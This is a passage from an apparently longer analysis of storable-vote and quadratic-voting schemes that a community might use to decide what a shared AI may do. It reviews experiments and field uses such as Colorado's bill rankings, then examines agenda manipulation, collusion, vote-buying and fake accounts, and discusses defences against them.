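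Earlier quadratic surveys relied on special software and a training video. Casella and Sanchez replaced the credits with four classes of votes. Each person chose one class and could cast at most one of its votes on any proposal. In the table, the exact weight is the weight each vote would have if a person divided four credits evenly. The last two columns come from Casella and Sanchez's 2019 working paper.

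| Class | Votes | Weight of each | Exact quadratic weight | Chose it | Should have chosen it, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9% | 13% |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 16% | 28% |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 35% | 35% |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 24% |

This ballot is easy to understand and keeps the main feature of quadratic voting, since a person who concentrates on fewer proposals has less total weight. But all the votes in a class weigh the same, so someone with intensities of 3, 2 and 1 can't cast votes in those proportions. The study therefore doesn't test the feature that let quadratic voting match the cooperative's stakes exactly. Respondents also concentrated their votes more than is optimal in theory. Four in ten chose the single red vote, even though it had only half the total weight of the blue votes.

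As at Columbia, neither scheme changed a result. The result on the immigration proposal came closest to changing. In the bonus-vote group, 129 people opposed it and 125 supported it, but the supporters had given it 4,340 points and the opponents 3,468. Majority voting therefore rejected a proposal whose supporters had more at stake. Since the two sides had fairly similar stakes in most proposals, this one mistake reduced majority voting's share of surplus in that group to 60 percent.

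The bonus vote should have corrected the mistake, but it slightly increased the opponents' lead, to 181 votes to 170. Twenty-three people whose top priority was immigration used their bonus vote on something else, and 16 of them were supporters. Another 20 used theirs on immigration although they cared more about something else, and 14 of them were opponents. If all 43 had followed their stated priorities, the proposal would have passed by 180 votes to 174. Casella and Sanchez found that these differences between supporters and opponents were small enough to be due to chance. A few people who don't use their bonus vote on what they care about most can thus decide a close vote.

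In the quadratic group, opponents of the immigration proposal outnumbered supporters and had more points, so rejecting it was the right result. The quadratic ballot rejected it by 124.6 to 124.4. The better outcome differed between the two groups, even though the researchers had assigned people to them at random.

### How the two schemes compared

Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group. They again tried several kinds of voter behaviour: people's actual choices, a statistical model of them, the choices that theory recommends, and an even mixture of recommended and random choices. The table gives averages over these behaviours. Its last column covers only the simulated ballots on which a minority won at least one proposal.

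| Simulated electorates | Scheme | Minority won at least one proposal | Share of surplus | Majority voting's share | Minority won and welfare fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Storable votes | 35% | 85% | 71% | 11% |
| Separate groups | Quadratic voting | 30% | 98% | 94% | 31% |
| Recalibrated groups | Storable votes | 29% | 91% | 84% | 22% |
| Recalibrated groups | Quadratic voting | 38% | 98% | 91% | 17% |
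| Combined groups | Storable votes | 18% | 94% | 89% | 14% |
| Combined groups | Quadratic voting | 34% | 97% | 89% | 13% |

The figures for separate and combined groups come from the final article in the *Journal of Politics*. Its appendix and the 2019 working paper give slightly different figures for the separate groups: 86 percent for storable votes, and 72 and 95 percent for majority voting. The recalibrated figures appear only in the working paper.

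The separate groups are a poor basis for comparing the two schemes, because majority voting left much more room for improvement in one than in the other. On immigration, majority voting achieved 24 percent of the surplus in simulations from the bonus-vote group and 85 percent in those from the quadratic group. For the working paper, Casella and Sanchez adjusted the draws so that views on immigration in each set of simulations matched those of all respondents. This changed majority voting's shares on that proposal to 49 and 54 percent. The final article simply draws both sets of electorates from all 619 respondents. This rules out simulations based on people's actual choices, because nobody filled in both ballots.

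These corrections reverse part of the comparison. Storable votes produced more minority victories than quadratic voting in the separate groups, but fewer once the electorates were similar. Quadratic voting had also seemed to give minorities harmful victories, but that tendency mostly disappeared. In every version, both schemes had a higher average share of surplus than majority voting, but none of the differences in average share is statistically significant in the final article. The simulations therefore give a designer some reason to expect either scheme to improve on majority voting, but little reason to prefer one to the other.

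Results based on people's actual choices are less favourable than the averages, especially for storable votes. In the separate groups, welfare fell on 28 percent of the ballots where storable votes gave a minority a victory, compared with 2 percent when everyone put the bonus vote on their top priority. For quadratic voting, the figures were 36 percent with actual choices and 14 percent with recommended ones. Under both schemes, completely random choices produced about the same total welfare on average as majority voting.

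Adding a regular vote on each proposal to the quadratic ballot made the scheme less sensitive to people's tendency to concentrate their votes. In the simulations from the quadratic group, minority victories fell from 30 to 19 percent, and the share of those victories that reduced welfare fell from 31 to 18 percent. In the cooperative, where everyone divides their credits perfectly, regular votes only make quadratic voting worse. They also lowered the share of surplus in the combined simulations from 97 to 95 percent. A designer might include regular votes if users are new to the scheme and likely to put all their credits on one decision.

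The schemes also tended to spread victories more evenly. When a minority won something in the combined simulations, people got more equal shares of what they wanted 75 percent of the time with storable votes and 85 percent with quadratic voting.

### What the simulations leave out

Every simulated Californian in the 10,000 elections is a copy of one of the 619 real respondents, so the simulations add no new observations of how people vote. If those respondents were unusual, all the simulated electorates are too. The method can estimate how much results would vary if chance had picked a different mix of similar people, but not how a different public would vote.

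The simulations also draw each voter independently, while real voters talk to each other and follow campaigns. The simulated voters never react to one another, so no majority moves its bonus votes to block a minority, as the sixty could in the cooperative. The estimates of minority victories are therefore most relevant to electorates without organized blocs.

The measure of welfare also has a weakness, because it relies on self-reported intensities. Casella and Sanchez did not pay people to divide their 100 points truthfully. The simplest reward, paying them according to the points they had placed on proposals where their side won, would have encouraged them to put points on proposals their side was likely to win. The Columbia students could give every contest a 10, although the researchers reduced this problem by scaling each student's scores to the same total. When simulated voters cast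 their votes according to their stated points, and the same points are used to measure welfare, some of the gain is automatic. The simulations that use people's actual choices are a stricter test, because some people voted differently from what their points implied.

The stakes were small or hypothetical as well. The Columbia students never actually had a bonus vote, and the Californians could affect only a donation. People might think harder about votes that decided how an AI treated their medical records, but they would also have more reason to organize and to mislead their opponents.

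People in both surveys saw all the contests or proposals before spending anything, so they didn't have to save votes. The students at Caltech and UCLA had to save votes without knowing what was coming, but for at most two further decisions. These studies don't show whether people sharing an AI that faces twenty decisions a year would still have votes left when an important one arrived.

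## Quadratic voting in surveys, legislatures and online funding

Outside the laboratory, people have mostly used quadratic voting to learn what a group cares about, and have left the decision to someone else. The cooperative's ballots, by contrast, are binding. People who only report an opinion have no reason to guess how others will vote or to hide their priorities from an opponent, but they have less reason to answer carefully.

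| Use | Who voted with credits | What was at stake | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey, 2016 | 2,103 people | Nothing | None |
| US opinion survey, 2018 | About a third of 3,551 people | Nothing | None |
| Brisbane trial | An unreported number of residents | Ten council votes | Councillors saw a summary |
| Colorado House Democrats, 2019 | 41 lawmakers | About 40 million dollars | Advisory |
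| Colorado Democrats, 2023 | Lawmakers in both chambers | State funding for 140 bills | Advisory |

In all five cases people started with a fresh budget, and nobody measured whether minorities got their way more often than under another rule.

### Credits instead of rating scales

Most opinion surveys ask people to rate each proposal separately on a Likert scale, for instance from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". People can choose the strongest answer every time. To see whether credits would help, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned registered American voters to three groups of just over a thousand each. The first group rated ten proposals, on matters such as abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. The second watched a 90-second video and then divided 100 credits among the same proposals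 at the quadratic price. The third did both, starting with the ratings.

People voting with credits put in more effort than those giving ratings. They spent an average of 132 seconds voting, compared with 102, and went back to change their answers on about a third of the proposals instead of a twelfth. They were almost as likely to finish the survey (65 percent against 68) but liked it a little less, scoring it 7.9 out of 10 instead of 8.5.

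Some of this extra work probably went into using up leftover credits, as Quarfoot and colleagues suspect. Most of the changes added votes, and fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal. Someone with two credits left, for example, doesn't have enough for a second vote on any proposal, but can cast a first vote on one they had meant to skip. The survey then records an opinion that the person may not hold. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest allowing fractions of a vote, or letting people keep unused credits for later.

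They also found that credits made opinions look more moderate. Ratings bunched at the ends of the scale on several proposals, while votes were closer to a bell curve. Much of this follows from the budget, because the squares of a person's ten votes can add up to no more than 100. The votes therefore can't average more than about 3.2 in size, on a scale that runs to 10. On one proposal, strong Democrats, weak Democrats and independents who lean Democratic gave clearly different ratings but cast similar votes. The similar votes don't show that these groups agree more than people thought, because equal budgets hide differences in how strongly people feel overall.

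At the end of the survey, respondents could tick the issues on which they wanted information about taking action, which gives some indication of whether votes predict behaviour. People who chose the strongest rating in favour ticked the box 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for people who cast three or more votes in favour. Votes were therefore no better than ratings at identifying a committed group, but they did show differences within it, since respondents who cast four or more votes were more likely to want information than those who cast three. However, ticking a box is a weak sign of commitment, and three of the six researchers worked for the company that built the voting software.

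### A test with money and letters

A later study, *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), used more demanding measures of behaviour. In October 2018, the researchers surveyed 3,551 US citizens on ten policies. One group used a rating scale, a second used the same scale and also said how important each issue was to them personally, and a third divided 100 credits among the policies. The researchers then told everyone that forty of them would win 100 dollars, and asked how much of the prize they would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration.

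Four months later, 1,569 of these people returned for further tasks. They could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could change a gift to another participant after learning that the recipient had supported immigration and opposed gun control.

Cavaillé and colleagues compared the behaviour of people at opposite ends of each scale. The table shows how much larger the difference was than with ratings alone, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

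| Behaviour | Credits | Ratings plus importance question |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Length of letter on the minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Cut in gift, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Cut in gift, as a share | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

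On gun control, 0.59 standard deviations is about 20 dollars. Credits clearly beat plain ratings on four of the six measures but did no better on the letters about the minimum wage. Their lead over the importance question is less certain. It was statistically significant for the two donations combined, mostly because of gun control, but not for the tasks four months later, when the sample was smaller.

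This measure also favours any method that produces few extreme answers. Moving every ordinary rating halfway towards the middle of the scale would double the measured effect without adding any information. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, reporting that the noise grew along with the signal and the ratio between them stayed much the same. They also lost 10 percent of responses in the group that used credits, compared with 4 percent in the other groups.

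Credits were most useful where nearly everyone gave the same rating. Most men and women strongly supported equal pay for equal work, so the ratings revealed little about who had a personal stake in it. When respondents used credits to vote, the share of women was steadily higher among those who cast more votes in favour. An AI developer could use credits to find the people who depend on a feature that everyone else merely approves of.

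A designer's easiest use of such a survey may be to check whether people's priorities differ enough to justify a binding vote budget. Asking people how important each issue is to them might be enough for this. Cavaillé and colleagues think such a question may be adequate for issues that are not highly politicised, and they leave open whether the quadratic rule matters at all or whether any fixed budget would work as well.

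### The Brisbane trial

A survey can still affect decisions if decision-makers see the results. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias tried this with city councillors in Brisbane, Australia. Residents gave their views on ten local issues using either credits or ratings, and each councillor received a summary of either the credit results or the ratings. The researchers expected councillors who saw the credit results to follow residents' wishes more closely, because they would know what residents cared about most.

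The two groups of councillors in the trial behaved almost identically. Where residents' support was 10 points higher, councillors' support was 7.4 points higher in the group with the credit results and 7.1 points higher in the group with the ratings.

This is weak evidence that the method makes no difference. The council has only 27 members, and both estimates were statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. On a rough calculation, each has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the difference between them has an even larger one, so the trial could easily have missed a strong effect. It is also too small to establish that credits can be used without harming decisions, though Bassetti and colleagues call the findings encouraging evidence of this. Councillors may also simply have voted with their parties.

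Bassetti and colleagues hoped for more than 500 residents but don't report how many took part. They planned to ask councillors whether the data had helped them decide, but they report no answers. They describe the random assignment as by councillor in one place and by suburb in another. They also credit Quarfoot and colleagues with showing that quadratic voting leads to more minority victories, but no minority could win anything in the 2016 survey because it decided nothing.

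### Ranking bills in Colorado

Colorado's House Democrats came closer to using credits to make a decision. Each spring, the state legislature has a limited sum to spend on new bills, which in 2019 was about $40 million. The Colorado Sun reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for it. The year before, each House Democrat had picked 15 bills. Chris Hansen, who later chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said this had produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly the same number of votes.

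Hansen replaced the 15 picks with quadratic voting. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to spread over 107 bills. A lawmaker could cast five votes for a favourite and have 75 tokens left for single votes on other bills. Many spread their tokens widely, and nobody put all 100 on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin.

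Hansen was pleased with the clearer ranking, but nobody can say whether credits led to better choices, because the House used only one method. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart there, thought this produced a similar outcome with less complication.

The ranking was advisory, and party leaders funded some bills that had ranked low, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. A proposal to legalise sports betting also received few votes, although it was one of the most important of the session. Hansen believed that his colleagues had sensibly refused to waste votes on bills that were sure to get funding. This is how people should vote according to the theory of quadratic voting, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to what they value. If the cooperative's supplier used old ballots to decide which of the AI's functions to keep, it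 might drop one that every resident considered essential but saw no need to vote for.

By 2021 the practice had spread to every Democrat in the legislature. Each received 100 credits, and the ballot included bills from both chambers (Colorado Politics, 2021). In 2023 the Democrats used 99 credits each to rank 140 bills. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) describes how they disagreed about how much the ranking mattered. The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called it "just one data point". Hansen said it correlated highly with which bills passed, and Kerry Donovan, a former senator, said it could determine whether a bill passed. The correlation doesn't show that the ranking affected the outcome, because bills with strong support would tend to pass anyway.

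RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, an account by the nonprofit that supplied the software in later years, reports that credits consistently gave leaders a clear list of priorities. It doesn't report whether lawmakers with unusual priorities got more of what they wanted. In 2023, bills to improve access for people with disabilities and to create an office for eating disorders ranked near the bottom. A few people may care intensely about such matters, but the published totals can't show whether any lawmakers did. The Democrats' ranking also left out Republicans, the legislature's main minority.

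### The open-meetings ruling

Lawmakers cast these votes anonymously, and RadicalxChange destroyed the individual ballots after adding them up. Hansen saw this as a strength, because colleagues could say what they wanted without pressure from one another. In July 2023 the conservative Public Trust Institute and a Colorado resident sued, arguing that the public had a right to see how each lawmaker had voted.

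The Denver District Court's order (2024) holds that the anonymous version of quadratic voting violated Colorado's open meetings law, though it calls quadratic voting useful and lawful when it complies with that law. The lawmakers had argued that there was no meeting, since each of them voted alone, and no secret ballot, since every bill still had to go through public hearings and votes. The judge answered that they were exchanging views on public business through a third party, and that the law protects the whole process of making policy as well as the final decision. The judge also found that by ranking the bills, the lawmakers had adopted a position by secret ballot, which the law forbids.

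He barred the Democrats from using the process again without full transparency. He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim to the voting records because state law required them to bring it in a separate lawsuit. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes the Democratic leaders as saying they were disappointed with the decision.

The ruling allowed the Democrats to keep using credits with named ballots, but they chose a simpler system. Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* describes it as a replacement for quadratic voting. In April 2024, Democrats used an online form to pick a limited number of top bills in each of three categories, and the party published every participant's choices. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey they use* (2024) reports that about 25 million dollars was available for an estimated 320 bills. Ties returned without the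 credits, and KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports that five bills shared first place among senators in the most expensive category.

The decision comes from one trial court applying one state's law, but public bodies elsewhere should not assume that calling a vote advisory exempts it from rules on openness. The judge's main concern was that voters must be able to hold their representatives to account. This doesn't apply when people vote only for themselves, so the cooperative's residents could keep their ballots secret. If they elected delegates to vote on the AI's rules, they would have good reason to want the delegates' ballots published.

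### Competitions and online funding

Taiwan's government has used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly competition for projects that serve the public. Each voter receives 99 points to spread over the entries. No official record found so far shows how many people voted, how much the winners depended on these votes rather than on the judges, or whether projects with small but devoted followings did better than they would have under ordinary voting.

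Online funding offers a clearer example of a binding result. Optimism, an organisation that runs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, pays developers for useful work they have already done. In its first funding round, in late 2021, about two dozen invited voters used quadratic voting to divide 1 million dollars. Inviting the voters kept people from voting through several accounts, a danger in any open online vote. Later rounds dropped the quadratic rule, and the third based each project's award on the median of the amounts voters proposed for it.

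The cooperative illustrates how much such a change matters to a minority. Suppose it has 6,000 euros to spend on improving how its AI handles repairs, disputes and records. All 100 residents welcome all three improvements, but the sixty value them at 3, 2 and 1 and the forty at 1, 2 and 3. With 14 credits each, they cast 220 votes for repairs, 200 for disputes and 180 for records. If the cooperative divides the money in proportion to the votes, the three improvements get 2,200, 2,000 and 1,800 euros.

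Suppose instead that each resident proposes dividing the money in proportion to their own values. The sixty propose 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 euros, and the forty propose 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The median matches the majority's proposal for every item, so records get 1,000 euros, just as they would if the forty had not voted. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far each proposal is from the middle, but an intense minority's proposals are often far from the middle, so the median ignores that intensity too.

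Dividing money is also easier on minorities than a yes-or-no vote. When each vote moves a little money, the forty get some for their priority even if they are outvoted, whereas a rule against permanent records either passes or fails.

### No binding use of storable votes

No known institution has used storable votes to make binding decisions. Colorado came fairly close in 2018, when each lawmaker had 15 votes to spread over many bills but could cast only one on each. A cooperative that adopted storable votes for its AI would therefore have no earlier institution's records to show how often people run out of votes, how many they hoard, or whether the losers accept a minority's victory.

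## Agenda control, collusion and false identities

People can gain by manipulating a binding vote on what an AI may do, and whoever writes the ballot has the best opportunity to do so. For a shared AI, that is often the developer, which may have a commercial interest in the result.

### Bundled, split and invented decisions

Suppose the company that supplies the cooperative's AI wants permission to keep permanent records. It could combine that proposal with the one on repairs. Every resident would then have 4 points at stake in the bundle and 2 in disputes, so the two groups would have the same priorities. The group of sixty would win both votes under either scheme, and total welfare would fall from 420 to 360.

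The supplier could also split the records proposal into several equal parts, such as messages, phone calls and visitors. With a single bonus vote each, the forty can defend only one part, even if they all agree on which one. They can defend every part if they have credits instead, because the credits needed for a decision rise with the square of the votes cast on it, so spreading a few votes over several decisions uses few credits.

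| How records appear on the ballot | Total welfare with one bonus vote | Total welfare with 14 credits |
|---|---|---|
| As one proposal | 420 | 420 |
| In a bundle with repairs | 360 | 360 |
| As 3 equal parts | 380 | 420 |
| As 12 equal parts | 365 | 380 |

The fall to 380 in the last row has a different cause from the others. With records split into twelve parts, the forty need so few credits to win every part that they can also win disputes, by 125 votes to 124. Splitting a group's top priority therefore hurts that group under the bonus vote and helps it under quadratic voting.

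Bundles are easy to spot when their parts are unrelated, and splits are easy to spot when several proposals are nearly identical. The cooperative could limit each proposal to one subject and publish a draft ballot so that residents can object to how it divides the issues. Someone other than the supplier should rule on the objections.

A ballot writer can also add a threatening proposal as a decoy. Suppose the supplier adds a proposal to show everyone's messages to the whole building. The sixty don't care about it but vote for it when the supplier asks, and each of the forty would lose 5 points if it passed. If the forty use their bonus votes against the decoy, they defeat it by 80 votes to 60, but the records proposal passes by 60 to 40. The sixty lose nothing by voting for the decoy, because they can't use those regular votes anywhere else.

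Credits are slightly more resistant to decoys. If the forty divide theirs in proportion to their stakes, they still win on records by 72 votes to 60 after one such decoy, but they lose by 56 to 60 after a second. Macías's rule of deducting votes only from the winners makes the problem worse, since the forty would lose the votes they used to defeat the decoy while its supporters kept theirs.

A decoy can be recognised in the results because its opponents spend heavily and its supporters spend no bonus votes or credits. The cooperative could discourage decoys by requiring ten residents to sponsor each proposal and to give up a small part of their budgets if it fails. That would also stop the supplier, which has no votes to lose, from adding proposals alone. The penalty has to be small, because a large one would also deter small groups from making sincere proposals.

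### Control over the order

Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, found that letting a chair control only the order of decisions makes very little difference, even though the chair might leave a favourite proposal until everyone else has used their bonus votes. In her model, a committee using the bonus-vote scheme votes on a known list of proposals one at a time, in an order the chair announces at the start.

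The other members know that the chair chose the order, so they can treat it as a signal of the chair's priorities. If they ignore it, nothing changes. But if everyone understands that the chair always puts their own top priority first and uses the bonus vote there, the others have less reason to compete for that proposal. In a committee of three with two proposals and evenly spread intensities, an ordinary member uses the bonus vote on the chair's top priority only if they value it at least 1.5 times as much as the other proposal. That happens a third of the time instead of half.

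The chair gains from this, while the other members compete more with each other over the remaining proposals. The table gives the predicted share of surplus when there are three proposals and the bonus vote has the same weight as a regular vote.

| Committee size | Majority voting | Bonus vote, order reveals nothing | Bonus vote, order reveals the chair's top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
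| 4 | 80.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

The chair's power lowers the share of surplus by 0.6 percentage points in the smaller committee and hardly changes it in the larger one. Even when the order reveals everything, the chair expects only about 2 percent more than another member in a group of three and 1 percent more in a group of four.

Casella then tested the model with 112 students at New York University. In some rounds a computer chose the order of three proposals, and in others a student acting as chair did. About 40 percent of the students always put their top priority in the same position when they were chair, but the other voters didn't seem to notice. Most students used the bonus vote on whatever they valued most, and total earnings came very close to the predictions. The chairs' earnings differed by less than 1 percent from what the theory predicts when the order reveals nothing about the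 chair's priorities.

These chairs couldn't add, drop or reword proposals, and all voters knew how much each proposal mattered to them before the first vote. Casella leaves control over what goes on the agenda to later work. She suspects her conclusion may carry over, since members of any committee can be unsure what will come up next. The cooperative example gives some reason to doubt this, since the forty lost on records when that proposal came up unexpectedly, and a supplier could arrange such a surprise. Publishing the whole list of proposals before the first vote prevents this, and putting them all on one ballot leaves no voting order to control.

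### Pooling credits

Voters can also manipulate quadratic voting by adopting each other's priorities. Suppose two people have 16 credits each, and one cares only about repairs and the other only about records. Alone, each buys 4 votes on their own priority. If both split their credits equally between repairs and records, each buys about 2.83 votes on each decision, for a combined 5.66. They gain because each additional vote a person buys on a decision takes more credits than the last, so two people can buy the same number of votes with fewer credits than one person could. In a group of *n* people with *n* different priorities, the same pact multiplies the votes on each priority by the square root of *n*.

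With a uniform price, the two people gain nothing from the pact, because each could cast 16 votes alone and together they would cast 8 + 8 = 16 on each decision.

Weyl analysed such pacts for quadratic voting in 2017. According to the summary in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, he assumes that colluders care only about their joint gain. They keep their total votes on each decision the same but divide them equally, which minimises the credits they spend together. This can leave some members worse off. For example, if one person was casting 4 votes on a decision and another none, casting 2 each reduces their combined spending from 16 credits to 8, but the second person now spends 4 credits on something they may not want.

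Georgescu and colleagues doubt that selfish people would agree to that. They count collusion as beneficial only if the vote totals stay the same, no member pays more than before and at least one pays less. Many pacts still meet these conditions. In one of their examples, five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option. The net total is 3 and the combined price is 157. If two of them instead cast 2 and 1 votes and the others cast none, the total is still 3 but the price falls to 5. People who all vote in the same direction can also save by swapping votes if their priorities differ in the right pattern, and Georgescu and colleagues expect that pattern in almost every real group.

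Under a fixed budget, colluders would spend these savings on more votes. For example, one majority member and one minority member of the cooperative have 14 credits each. When they vote separately, their ballots add up to 2 votes for repairs and 2 against records, and cancel out on disputes. If each puts 7 credits on supporting repairs and 7 on opposing records, together they cast 5.29 votes on each. Both members are better off, and in both decisions the pact favours the side with the larger stake.

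Pacts do harm when outsiders bear the losses. Suppose 100 people with 14 credits each vote on two proposals. The first would give 3 points to each member of a group of 30, the second would do the same for a different group of 30, and each proposal would take 2 points from everyone else. Both should fail, since each would produce 90 points of gains and 140 points of losses. If everyone votes separately, both fail by 168 votes to 93. If the two groups agree to support both proposals, they pass by 159 votes to 106, and total welfare falls from 280 to 180. The same deal would work under majority voting, where the pact would have 60 of the 100 votes.

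An organiser may notice a pact when people suddenly spend heavily on something they never cared about, or when many ballots are identical. As the main remedy, Georgescu and colleagues recommend making it impossible for people to prove how they voted. In the first example, a partner who secretly puts all 16 credits on their own priority gets 6.83 votes there instead of 5.66, so strangers have good reason not to trust each other. Couples and close friends may keep the pact anyway.

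A large electorate also offers some protection against collusion. Weyl concluded that a pact has to be large to spoil the result, and Georgescu and colleagues give the square root of the number of people as an example. In California that would be about 6,000 people, which they consider hard to coordinate. In an AI service with 10,000 voters it would be only 100 people, fewer than many online forums have. Software agents like Grandi's voting avatars could make such pacts easier to arrange and keep.

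### Buying votes

Bribery works like a pact, except that the buyer pays in money. It can be cheap in a large electorate because each vote is unlikely to change the result. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal and each is equally likely to be on either side. Someone who switches sides lowers their chance of getting the result they want by about 0.8 percentage points. If that result is worth 10 euros to them, they lose 8 cents on average. A buyer who persuades 150 opponents to switch moves the margin by 300 votes, three times its typical size, and nearly always wins. At 8 cents each, this costs 12 euros. Many people would refuse or ask for more, but a company could easily pay a hundred times as much.

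Under a vote budget, a vote buyer can ask people who already agree, but care more about something else, to spend their bonus votes or credits on the buyer's issue. This is an easier request than asking people to vote against their beliefs.

Vote-buying is an established concern in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on a blockchain and usually give members one vote per token. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* that active vote-buying marketplaces exist. They also prove that, in their model of DAOs, the risk of systemic bribery rises as power becomes more widely spread. Spreading votes among many users, as a shared scheme is meant to do, can therefore make buying them more attractive.

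Low turnout helps the buyer further. In an example from Fábrega and colleagues, half the voters skip the vote, and apart from the largest holders, voters favour the proposal by two to one. The largest holders can then defeat it with 12.6 percent of all tokens.

A secret ballot stops a vote buyer from checking how a resident voted, but organisers can undermine this by publishing individual ballots, even anonymously. A buyer could tell a resident to cast exactly 1.37 votes on disputes and then look for that number. Publishing only the totals is safer. If the cooperative elects delegates and publishes their votes, a buyer can check those too, so the delegates need rules against accepting payments.

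### One person with many accounts

Someone who opens several accounts can use them as colluding voters would, without having to trust a partner. If they spread *w* credits evenly over *n* accounts, each account buys √(*w*/*n*) votes and together they buy √(*nw*), √*n* times as many as one account would. Fourteen credits spent on one decision buy 3.74 votes from one account and 7.48 from four.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) show in *Concave is the New Linear* that charging a fee for each account doesn't solve the problem of false identities. They study rules that base an account's votes only on its balance, mainly concave rules, under which each further token adds fewer votes than the last. Designers propose such rules to limit the power of the rich. Under the quadratic rule, an attacker gets the most votes by leaving as much in each account as the account costs to open and use.

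Suppose each account costs 1 credit. Someone with 100 credits can then open 50 accounts, put 1 credit in each and cast 50 votes, instead of 10 from a single account. With 10,000 credits they can cast 5,000 votes instead of 100. Their votes grow in proportion to their wealth, as they would if every vote had the same price. Raising the cost of an account to 4 credits would halve both totals, but a hundred times the wealth would still buy a hundred times the votes. Bennett and colleagues prove that this happens under every concave rule of the kind designers propose, as long as each account costs a fixed amount.

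They estimated the cost of such an attack by calculating how much someone would have to spend to match all the votes cast on each of 50 recent proposals at five large DAOs. At Uniswap, the most expensive of the five, the average was about 303 million dollars with one vote per token, but about 75,000 dollars under quadratic voting for an attacker with many accounts. Across the five DAOs, quadratic voting made the attack between 1,172 and 4,039 times cheaper. These figures are calculated, not taken from observed attacks, and they assume that honest members neither split their own tokens nor vote in larger numbers when they see the attack coming.

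A shared AI would more likely give every new account its own budget, so an attacker with *n* accounts would get *n* full budgets, whatever the price of a vote. To pass the cooperative's records proposal, an attacker would need 11 false accounts with the bonus vote, where the forty lead by 20 votes, and 17 with credits, where they lead by 60.

False accounts would distort majority voting as well, but a vote budget gives each of them extra weight because none of the budget is needed for other decisions. A real majority member casts one vote for the records proposal and uses the rest on repairs and disputes, while a false account can cast 2 votes with the bonus vote and 3.74 with credits. This advantage grows with the number of decisions. Compared with a person who spreads a budget evenly over *K* decisions, a false account that saves everything for one of them casts *K* times as many votes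 if votes are freely storable, and √*K* times as many under quadratic voting. With twenty decisions, it counts as 20 ordinary supporters under freely storable votes and about 4.5 under quadratic voting.

A burst of new accounts that all spend their whole budget on one proposal is suspicious, but people who join because a proposal alarms them look much the same. The organiser has to find out whether the accounts belong to real people. The cooperative can check voters against its list of residents, and Optimism could invite its voters, but a public AI service has no such list.

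Bennett and colleagues discuss several ways to check that each account belongs to a different person, including biometric scans and vouching by acquaintances. These checks can invade people's privacy or exclude those who can't or won't enrol, and attackers can buy credentials from people who have passed. The checks work only if buying enough credentials to win costs more than winning is worth. A waiting period before an account can vote stops only hurried attacks. The system could also require a proposal to win a second vote under a different rule, or to win support from a minimum number of verified people. For an AI service, I would give vote budgets only to verified people and let other accounts comment, even though this prevents some genuine users from voting.

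### Discounting support from connected people

A designer who cannot check identities can look at which people agree with each other. Fábrega and colleagues do this to measure how concentrated power is. They use past votes to estimate which accounts have owners with closely aligned interests, then group those accounts and treat each group as one voter. By this measure, someone who spreads tokens over many accounts has as much power as before.

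Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, use connections to change the results themselves. They worked with Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. Gitcoin had been using quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting. Under quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Ten donations of 1 euro produce 100 euros, of which 90 are a subsidy from a shared fund. If the fund is too small, all the subsidies shrink in proportion.

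This formula rewards projects that can mobilise many small donors, including donors who give as a favour to a friend. Under the replacement, which Miller and colleagues call connection-oriented quadratic funding, a project earns a subsidy when different groups support it, as follows:

1. The organiser assigns donors to social groups, with a weight for how strongly each person belongs to each group.
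2. For every pair of groups, the formula leaves out donors who belong to both and adds up the weighted donations from each side.
3. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.
4. The project's subsidy is the total over all pairs, counting each pair in both directions.

The table applies this to ten donors who give 1 euro each, when the groups don't overlap.

| How the ten donors are connected | Subsidy before scaling |
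|---|---|
| No two in the same group | 90 euros |
| Five groups of two | 40 euros |
| Two groups of five | 10 euros |
| All in one group | 0 euros |

A person with ten accounts would gain nothing from the extra accounts if the organiser recognised all ten as one group. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they had funded. It treated two people who gave to the same projects as closely connected.

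After the new formula became available in late 2023, organisers used it, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 funding rounds. Those rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. All eight thought the new formula distributed money better, and six complained that the old one favoured the most popular projects. But four worried that people would have less reason to take part, because advertising a project no longer helped it as much.

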